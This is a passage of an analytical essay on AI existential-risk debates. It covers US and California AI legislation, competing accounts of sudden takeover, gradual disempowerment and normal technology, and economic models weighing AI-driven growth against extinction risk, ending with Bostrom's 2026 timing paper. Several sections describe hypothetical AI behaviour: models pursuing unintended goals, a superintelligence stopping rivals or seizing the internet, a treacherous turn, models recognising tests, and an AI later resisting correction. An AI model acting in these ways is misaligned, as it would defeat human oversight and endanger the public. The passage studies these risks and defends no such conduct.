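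The attorney general, Rob Bonta, took OpenAI to court three days later. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that Bonta had been investigating an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and had served a subpoena on OpenAI in September. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though California also has older, broader laws against deceiving the public.

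Congress could override both states' laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order did not cancel any of them. In June 2026 two House members, a Republican and a Democrat, published a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. A safety group objected that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

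In September, Senate negotiators proposed a stronger draft bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It too would override state AI laws. Supporters of SB 53 would have to decide whether to give up a modest law already in force for a federal power that a sceptical administration might never use.

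Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicts that Democratic control could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

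## Sudden takeover, gradual loss of control or normal technology: three accounts from 2025

Legislators could set thresholds for deaths and damage without agreeing on what would cause a disaster. In 2025, writers and researchers gave three very different accounts of the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expected a superintelligence to take over and kill everyone. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors thought people could lose control slowly, through many ordinary decisions to let machines do more. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor thought people could stay in charge of AI, as they had with electricity and the internet.

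### The case for a ban

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The title leaves out a condition. They claim that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding of AI. They do not claim that a safe superintelligence is impossible.

Their argument starts from how companies make AI. Engineers run a process that adjusts billions of numbers until a model's output improves, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can read the model's goals off those numbers. Training a model to succeed at long, difficult tasks also rewards persistence, so the model comes to act as if it wants things.

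An AI may end up pursuing goals that have little to do with what its makers rewarded. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution. Human ancestors who liked sweet food got more energy and left more descendants, who went on to invent sweeteners with no calories. Someone who knew only what evolution had favoured could hardly have predicted those sweeteners.

Yudkowsky and Soares next use Bostrom's argument about resources, and add that the machine would have a reason to stop people from building a rival. They are sure it would win but don't claim to know how, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess program without knowing its moves. *The Stories We Govern By*, a 2025 comparison of rival visions of AI, quotes their institute, MIRI, as expecting a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity "either directly or as a side-effect of other operations". Engineers normally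 learn from their failures, but there might be no survivors to learn from a failure to align a superintelligence.

The two authors therefore want an international treaty to stop the race. They suggest banning anyone from owning more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and making it illegal to publish research on more powerful training methods. If a country refused to comply, they would want other governments to destroy its data centres, by air strike if nothing else worked. Bostrom replied in 2026 that not building superintelligence would also lead to deaths.

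The book reached the *New York Times* best-seller list. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, called it clear and compelling. Adam Becker wrote in *The Atlantic* that it failed to make a scientific case. Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, complained that the authors barely argued for a sudden jump in capability, although their case seemed to need one. The philosopher William MacAskill thought the comparison with evolution was weak, because developers can test a model in many situations and change what they reward.

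Collier's and MacAskill's objections are the most serious, because they concern whether developers can get useful practice on weak models. If capability rises in small steps, developers can find odd goals in these models and learn to correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a correction that works on a model too weak to take over may fail on one that is strong enough. That is plausible enough to make the danger worth taking seriously, but "everyone dies" requires the corrections to fail almost every time, and the book gives much less reason to believe that.

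### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute asked for something similar on 22 October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. The institute's 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause. The 2025 statement has no time limit, but it does not mention chips, inspections or air strikes.

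Hinton, Bengio and Steve Wozniak, who had all signed earlier warnings, signed this one too. Other signatories included Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, though all three had signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

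The preamble helps explain this range, since it mentions economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and national security before extinction. Someone could sign because they expected a takeover or because they feared for workers or civil liberties.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe in which no AI plots against people. They argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but mostly because these institutions can't run without human work. This dependence is easy to overlook because there has never been an economy or a state without it.

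A shopper can buy coffee because many people earn a living growing, shipping and brewing it, and they spend their wages on other things. In the United States, pay for labour has been about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI did the work more cheaply, wages would no longer give most people influence over what the economy produces.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues note that "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and so depend less on their citizens, tend to be less responsive to them. A government that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines would depend on its citizens even less. Culture's dependence on people is a similar safeguard. An ideology that ruins its followers eventually runs short of people to spread it, but AI systems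 could keep spreading it.

People could grow richer while losing influence. Suppose, for illustration, that people direct 95% of an economy's spending and AI systems direct 5%. If human-directed spending grows by 2% a year and AI-directed spending by 20%, people will have 81% more to spend after 30 years but will direct only about 13% of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute when people can no longer meet their basic needs. If demand from AI systems tripled the price of food over those 30 years, people could buy 40% less of it than at the start.

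Kulveit and colleagues warn that if governments taxed the machines and shared out the money, citizens could come to depend on the state, losing power over it as it gained power over them. Countries or companies that keep people in charge may also lose to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many major decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical ones, and building AI "delegates" to represent people's interests. They admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

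They also argue that solving the alignment problem for individual machines would not be enough. Even if every system did exactly what its owner asked, competition among the owners could still produce an economy that had no place for most people.

### Many small blows

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh had already separated sudden from gradual disasters in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Kasirzadeh calls an existential risk "decisive" if an abrupt, large-scale event would cause the catastrophe, and "accumulative" if smaller disruptions would weaken society over time until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

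Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, hackers use networks of household devices to attack power grids, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. People might cope with any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to handle. Distrust, for example, makes it harder to organise a response to an attack.

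This account gives critics of the 2023 letters and people who fear extinction a reason to work together. If manipulation and surveillance can add up to an existential catastrophe, reducing them also reduces existential risk. The claim that the collapse would be permanent, which it must be to count as existential, is the hardest part to defend, because societies have recovered from terrible wars and plagues.

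Kasirzadeh fears nearly the opposite conditions from Kulveit's group, though they are often mentioned together. In her scenario institutions break down, whereas in theirs institutions stop serving people even though they may work very well, with rising output and less crime.

### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that both scenarios portray people as too passive. He says they include the feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it down. People who lose work or freedom tend to organise. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Today's threatened workers are often skilled professionals,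 who may be better at organising.

Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would follow one path. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over companies. He expects some groups to depend on AI and defend it while others fight it. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectation of superintelligence changes society enough to redirect the technology. This could happen before anyone builds a superintelligence, and could prevent one from being built.

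This is a good objection to any claim that the slide would be smooth, and Americans' turn against AI in 2026 is consistent with it. It is a weaker objection to the claim that people would lose in the end. The Luddites did not stop the power loom, and Jedlička grants that their direct impact was often short-lived. Workers in 1811 could at least withhold labour that employers needed, a power Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose. Jedlička slightly overstates his case against Kasirzadeh, who allows for partial recoveries. Jedlička also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a revolt, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order.

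### Why normal technology spreads slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool and that its effects will arrive over decades, because inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them well are separate jobs. They also count electricity as normal, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

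Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, and productivity gains took nearly 40 years to appear. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5% of working hours. Uses where mistakes are dangerous spread even more slowly. One company's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

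Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that this must give AI power, because people decide what a system may do. Companies can audit it, limit its access and install automatic cut-offs, and they have reason to, because unreliable AI is bad for business. A robot that robbed a shop when asked to fetch paperclips quickly, for example, would never be put in charge of a factory.

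They therefore call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could reveal whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled out an impact. The comparison supports their call for more research, but it also shows that a speculative risk can deserve the kind of urgent attention the asteroid received.

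### Resilience or non-proliferation

Non-proliferation means limiting who controls powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would fail because the methods are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think it would make society fragile. If thousands of products relied on one company's model, one flaw could expose them all, as flaws in Microsoft Windows did when computer worms spread in the 2000s.

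Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means limiting the damage wherever it comes from. Hospitals and power companies could use AI to find holes in their own software before attackers do, and firms that make DNA to order could screen for dangerous sequences. Much of this would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that one of their preferred measures, promoting open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty, on the other hand, would give governments and a few monitored laboratories enormous power. Governments can't fully guard against both uncontrolled AI and concentrated power, so it matters which account is right.

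In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan added in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that freely available models were at most a few months behind the best ones. If restrictions provide only a few months' delay, they argued, governments should use that time to strengthen defences. They contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium. Supporters of a treaty would reply that AI needs advanced chips, which very few factories can make. That holds for now, but the argument would be weaker if training needed fewer chips.

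### What 2026 did to the slow-diffusion argument

Economic data up to the spring of 2026 fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) took up their question of whether AI is normal. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he agreed with them about jobs, because economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5% and employment was rising even in some occupations that looked easy to automate. Later evidence fits their account less well. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported in November that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from its pre-pandemic trend, and named AI as a possible cause.

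In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls slow diffusion an excuse for what the models still can't do. He argues that a machine with the abilities of a skilled immigrant could, like the immigrant, be useful to an employer almost at once. Figures showing slow adoption are consistent with both his explanation and Narayanan and Kapoor's. But if Patel is right, adoption should speed up sharply once the models gain the missing abilities, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to hold it back even then.

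Capabilities have advanced quickly in the meantime. Google announced in May that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan objected that the "single prompt" was thousands of lines long, and that Google had not released the code or checked whether the agents had copied it. But they agreed that there was mounting evidence of agents working for very long periods with little or no help.

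Their essay also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. Metaculus also compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots over the summer and found a statistical tie. In the spring of 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points per question. The tie doesn't refute the prediction, but the bots' gains since then count against it.

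### Who intends to kill?

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts disasters that would kill all or almost all people by who, if anyone, meant to kill, and gives a story for each of five cases.

| Who intends to kill | What happens | Closest account |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Solar panels for machines replace farmland, and people starve | Gradual disempowerment |
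| States | Automated border defences escalate into a world war | Accumulative risk |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen | Misuse, which Narayanan and Kapoor would meet with resilience |
| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse an attack in simulated worlds, then carry it out | Misuse, as above |
| AI systems | Two AIs seize the internet, win a war and later use the survivors as raw material | Sudden takeover |

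The three accounts don't fit these categories perfectly. If a superintelligence killed everyone as a side effect of building factories, as MIRI thinks it might, the disaster would belong in the first row because nobody would have intended it. Sudden and gradual disasters can therefore share a category. Critch and Tsimerman also leave out futures in which people survive without any power, which Kulveit and colleagues would count as existential catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay, so they don't address the automated war.

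### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement comes from how people picture AI to begin with. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024, along with 57 interviews with AI professionals. It found people arguing over whether AI's abilities are designed by engineers or emerge from scale, whether a system is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow development. It also cites an earlier analysis of 30 years of *New York Times* coverage, which found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hope for benefits such as better healthcare.

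Yudkowsky and Soares think of AI as something that grows and acquires goals, while Narayanan and Kapoor think of it as a tool. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) describes these as "mutually contradictory worldviews that each seem tautological to those who subscribe to them". Evidence could still change people's minds on at least three points.

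One question is how quickly capability becomes power. Slow adoption by businesses is good evidence about jobs but poor evidence about takeover. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves note that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and an escaped AI would not have to either. *AI is not normal technology* adds that effects that start gradually may not stay gradual. How much AI speeds up its own development is more relevant evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute warned in November 2026 that self-improvement without human involvement had come much closer.

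The accounts also differ on whether developers would detect dangerous goals in time. Narayanan and Kapoor's paperclip robot would fail early tests because it doesn't understand what people want, but those tests would not catch a machine preparing Bostrom's treacherous turn. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that detecting deception is an engineering problem, and that developers are helped by being able to look inside the model. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* notes that models increasingly recognise tests. This makes passing a test less reassuring, though it doesn't show that any model is hiding a plan to take over.

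Finally, people might or might not be able to keep their institutions responsive once those institutions no longer need their work. Rentier states are the closest precedent, and their outcomes vary. Norway has stayed a democracy despite its oil, probably because it was one before the oil arrived, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in the state's source of revenue. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse, pay taxes and serve in the army, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state needed almost none of its people.

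## Economic models of growth against extinction risk

People who disagree about whether a superintelligence would harm its makers can still ask how much risk would be worth taking to get one. Economists have tools for this question, because governments already weigh money against deaths when they decide how much to spend on safer roads or cleaner air. Since 2023 a few economists have applied these tools to human extinction. Their main models calculate the highest probability of extinction worth accepting, rather than estimating how likely extinction is. Readers can compare that threshold with the surveys.

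### How long to let the AI run

The best-known model comes from *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a working paper by the Stanford economist Charles Jones that *American Economic Review: Insights* published the following year. In the model, a planner decides for everyone how many years to use AI. While AI is in use, consumption per person grows by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but each year also brings a 1% chance that everyone dies. Once use stops, the danger ends and people keep what they have gained.

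To compare lives with consumption, Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000. Consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption. Using AI for one more year therefore brings an expected loss of life worth 1% × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so the planner chooses to use AI for another year.

As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption. The planner stops when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss (1% × 10) then equals the gain. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure as risk aversion.

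If risk aversion is 1, well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times its starting level, and accepts a 33% chance of extinction. If risk aversion is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% total chance of extinction.

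The annual risk matters just as much. At 2% a year, the expected loss in the first year is 2% × 6 = 12%, which is more than the gain, so the planner never starts using AI, compared with 40 years of use at the lower risk figure. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

### A single gamble

The role of risk aversion is easier to see in a simpler case. Suppose AI will immediately either raise consumption tenfold or kill everyone. Let *u*(*c*) be the utility, or well-being, that a person gets from a year with consumption *c*. Set today's consumption at 1 and the utility of being dead at 0. The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is *u*(*c*) divided by *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the extra utility from a little more consumption. Today this value should equal 6.

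With logarithmic utility, *u*(*c*) = *a* + ln *c*. Since *u*′(*c*) = 1/*c*, the value of a year of life today is simply *a*, so *a* = 6. Utility is 6 now and would be 6 + ln 10 ≈ 8.3 after a tenfold rise. If the chance of extinction is *p*, the gamble is worth (1 − *p*)(6 + ln 10) on average. This equals 6 when

*p* = ln 10 / (6 + ln 10) ≈ 28%.

With risk aversion of 2, *u*(*c*) = *a* − 1/*c*. Now *u*′(*c*) = 1/*c*², so the value of a year of life today is *a* − 1, and *a* must be 7. Utility is 7 − 1 = 6 today and 7 − 0.1 = 6.9 after a tenfold rise, which gives a break-even risk of about 13%. Even infinite consumption only brings utility up to 7, because 1/*c* can't fall below zero. The break-even risk is then

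*p* = 1 − 6/7 = 1/7 ≈ 14%.

Utility with a ceiling like this is called bounded. Someone with average American consumption already has six sevenths of the maximum utility that wealth could provide, so even unlimited riches can't justify a large chance of losing it. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so a planner promised infinite consumption would accept any risk short of certain death. Jones finds that result unappealing, and it is a good reason to distrust logarithmic utility in extreme cases.

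The assumption that utility is bounded is also a guess about extreme cases. Estimates of risk aversion come from ordinary choices, such as how much to work or save, and nobody has observed how people value a thousandfold rise in consumption.

### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones's second model also has a one-off gamble, but it includes 2% growth without AI. The table shows the highest extinction risk that the planner would accept. For risk aversion of 2 and infinite consumption, that maximum is 7.1% instead of 14%, because ordinary growth would eventually provide much of the same benefit.

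| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the last two rows, halving mortality matters far more than infinite wealth. A tenth car adds much less to a person's life than the first, but an extra year of life at age 150 could be as good as one at 50. The ceiling on utility therefore doesn't limit the value of longer life, and the planner can weigh deaths avoided directly against deaths risked.

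Jones supposes that AI cuts the chance of dying from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. He also discounts future well-being by 1% a year. A constant stream of good years is then worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 years today without AI, and 1/(0.01 + 0.005) ≈ 67 years with it. Since 50 is 75% of 67, a 25% risk of extinction would be worth taking for the longer lives alone.

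This is a very large benefit to assume. The model leaves out medical progress made without AI, which would also reduce mortality. Bostrom's 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence also relies on life expectancy.

### Future generations

In Jones's first model, caring about future people does not make a planner more cautious. Everyone who would lose by extinction would also gain from higher consumption, so adding a trillion future people multiplies the loss and the gain equally.

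In the second model, caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical benefit, discounting the future much less lowers the risk that a planner with risk aversion of 2 accepts from 7.1% to 3.1%. With no discounting, the acceptable risk falls to zero, since ordinary growth would eventually get people close to the ceiling and there would be endless time to enjoy it. But if AI also halves mortality, caring more about the future raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every future generation benefits from longer lives.

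The second result partly reflects how the model counts people. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality means a permanently faster-growing population. He offers a simpler case in which the same number of people are born each year and life expectancy doubles. The population doubles too, and a planner who adds up everyone's well-being would accept a 50% chance of extinction in exchange. A person who thinks that losing all future generations is worse than the sum of the individual deaths would reject that trade. Jones notes that many people's instincts differ from those of his planner, who treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population.

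### A threshold of 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a much stricter answer in *The Economics of p(doom)*, first circulated in 2025. They assume that AI takes over the main decisions in the economy and that consumption then grows by 30% a year instead of 1.75%. With risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, their planner accepts a one-off extinction risk only if it is below 0.28%, which is lower than even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner would accept the takeover only if extinction came at least 196 years later.

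The gap between Jones's result and Growiec and Prettner's is puzzling at first. Jones's planner accepts a 4.9% risk of extinction when risk aversion is 2. Growiec and Prettner assume faster growth and lower risk aversion, both of which should make their planner accept more risk than his. Their omission of medical benefits doesn't explain the gap, because Jones's 4.9% figure omits them too.

The explanation is the value they put on being alive. Jones adjusts his utility function so that a year of life is always worth six years of consumption, whatever the degree of risk aversion. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at a bare subsistence level of consumption. Their thresholds imply that people initially consume about 47,000 times that level, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could subsist on $1. With that starting point, the value of life in their formula rises steeply with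 risk aversion. The last column of the table repeats their calculation with Jones's value of six.

| Risk aversion | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Growiec and Prettner's threshold | Threshold if the value were 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | About 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | About 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

At Jones's consumption figure of $40,000, the middle row implies a value of about $17 million for a year of life, roughly 70 times the value he considers typical. Growiec and Prettner say their results are robust to many parameter choices, but they did not vary this one. It accounts for nearly all of the difference, so the 0.28% figure is a poor guide to policy.

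They also improve on Jones's model by allowing for delayed disasters. An AI might start out with good goals and later resist correction when people discover a mistake in them. A planner who considers only the moment of takeover would miss that risk.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate that the planner in their model would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction. They assume logarithmic utility because a planner with higher risk aversion would give up almost all consumption.

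With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, average utility per year, weighted by the discount rate, is ln 47,000 + 0.30/0.03 ≈ 20.8. A 10% chance of extinction reduces that by a tenth, or 2.08. Cutting consumption to one eighth does equal harm, since ln 8 ≈ 2.08. This cut is less severe than it sounds, because an economy that grows by 30% a year multiplies eightfold in about seven years, which would return people to today's standard of living. The calculation assumes that paying this much makes AI completely safe, but nobody offers such a guarantee.

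### What to spend on safety

Jones returned to the subject in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), which assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much it would be worth spending to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is therefore worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

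In his baseline, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade and that spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, even if future generations are given no value. Counting a future population as large as today's raises this to 29.5%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly those where the risk was small and the spending ineffective.

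These recommendations look too high by the paper's own numbers. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, and in the model it cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000 per person. The March 2025 draft seems to compare the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of only one.

The baseline therefore doesn't justify the spending, but a larger risk might. If the risk were 5%, the median in the AI Impacts surveys, spending a year's GDP would reduce it by 1.25 percentage points. That reduction would be worth $125,000 per person and cost $85,000. The first few projects could also be far better value than the average. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent only about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020, so there may be cheap research that nobody has funded.

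In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They think this approach suits a democracy better than the longtermist argument, which would require people alive now to make extreme sacrifices for those who might live later.

Expecting one disaster can also weaken the case for preventing a later one. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) shows that the risk of extinction works like a higher discount rate, because people may not be around to enjoy a distant benefit. If the risk is 1% a year, there is a 37% chance that anyone will be alive in a century, so protection that starts then is worth much less today.

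### Could faster growth be safer?

In Jones's models, doing without AI is perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that the world is already dangerous because it has nuclear weapons and the means to engineer viruses. A world that stopped inventing would keep these dangers and never find better defences.

Suppose that today's technology carries a 0.1% risk of extinction each year until new inventions make it safe. If that takes 100 years, the total risk is about 9.5%. If faster progress cuts the wait to 50 years, the total risk is about 4.9%. If progress stops and the annual risk never falls, extinction is eventually certain, though it may take thousands of years.

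Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer people give up more consumption for safety, since they have less use for extra goods and more to lose. Risk would then follow what economists call a Kuznets curve, rising as a society develops dangerous technology and falling once it is rich enough to pay for protection. Faster growth would make risk start falling sooner.

The argument works for "state risk", which comes from living with a technology, but is weaker for "transition risk", which comes from developing one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples of transition risk include building an AI with unknown and immediate effects, the case Bostrom and Yudkowsky fear.

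If the yearly danger of a transition is proportional to its speed, going twice as fast doubles the yearly danger but halves the time, so the total danger stays the same. If the yearly danger grows with the square of the speed, going twice as fast doubles the total. People who want to slow AI down believe that safety researchers need time to learn from one system before companies build the next, which could make the danger grow this way.

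Policy also has to keep up with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a case in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, however fast technology advances. In that case, humanity has some chance of surviving forever if progress is slow and none if it is fast. Their main result also concerns speeding up technology in general, so it does not support accelerating AI while research on defences continues at its old pace. In the abstract of their December 2025 version, they write that the safest rate of progress is "typically positive and may easily be high", which leaves open whether the present rate is already above it.

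Thorstad, who criticised the intelligence explosion hypothesis, objected to an earlier version of the model, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, he pointed out that it made consumption the source of existential risk, when new technology is the more likely source. The later version partly answers this objection by tying risk directly to the level of technology, but safety in the model still depends on somebody choosing good policies as people get richer.

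### Who is the planner?

No such planner exists, and *modifying jones ai dilemma model*, one reader's reworking of Jones's equations, calls the assumption that society can decide collectively about AI "a big if". Competition could lead companies to take a gamble they would all prefer to avoid. Suppose a planner would accept a risk of 14% and the true risk is 20%. If four companies are already building superintelligence, a fifth might raise the risk only from 20% to 21%. It weighs that percentage point against everything it stands to gain, and joins in. The other four can reason the same way. Jones notes that AI laboratories don't pay for the huge costs they impose on others, and raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

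Competition between states also weakens the hope that wealth will bring safety. In the discussion under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. The nuclear arms race supports this, since two of the world's most powerful countries led it.

The models also leave out much of what people might want from the future. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls this line of research indispensable but argues that measuring consumption, utility and survival reveals little about what a good life would contain. In Jones's model, for example, a world where people are rich but powerless, as in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, would count as a success.

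Even a perfect planner would be risking the lives of people who had not agreed to it. Growiec and Prettner point out that the decision may fall to a few heads of AI companies, whose business careers suggest that they are less cautious than most people. Reasonable people would also accept different levels of risk, because they have different amounts to lose. In the example with risk aversion of 2, a person with average consumption would accept a 14% chance of extinction in return for infinite wealth. Someone with half the average would accept 29%, and someone with twice the average only 7%. Extinction would kill all three, but they would all consent only if the risk were 7% or less.

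## Bostrom's 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Nick Bostrom famously argued for putting safety before speed. The galaxies that people might settle will last for billions of years, so even a very long delay would lose only a small fraction of that time, whereas an existential catastrophe would lose all of it. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of it, the same expected loss as a one-percentage-point risk of losing everything. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

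This argument takes an impersonal view, which counts the value of future people whose existence depends on our choices. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper published in February 2026, Bostrom instead adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway. In practice, he considers people alive today. On this view, extinction is terrible because it would kill eight billion people, but the loss of later generations adds nothing to the harm.

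About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building one to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette. He writes that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a ban.

### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. He assumes that people without superintelligence have 40 years left on average, roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years.

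If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, people can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years on average. This is more than 40 years when

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The general formula also allows for the quality of life. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the annual risk of death before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching now then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

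*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life is as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, at the same quality as now, the threshold would be one third. The 97% figure therefore depends on an end to ageing. Bostrom said in the comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had picked 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high.

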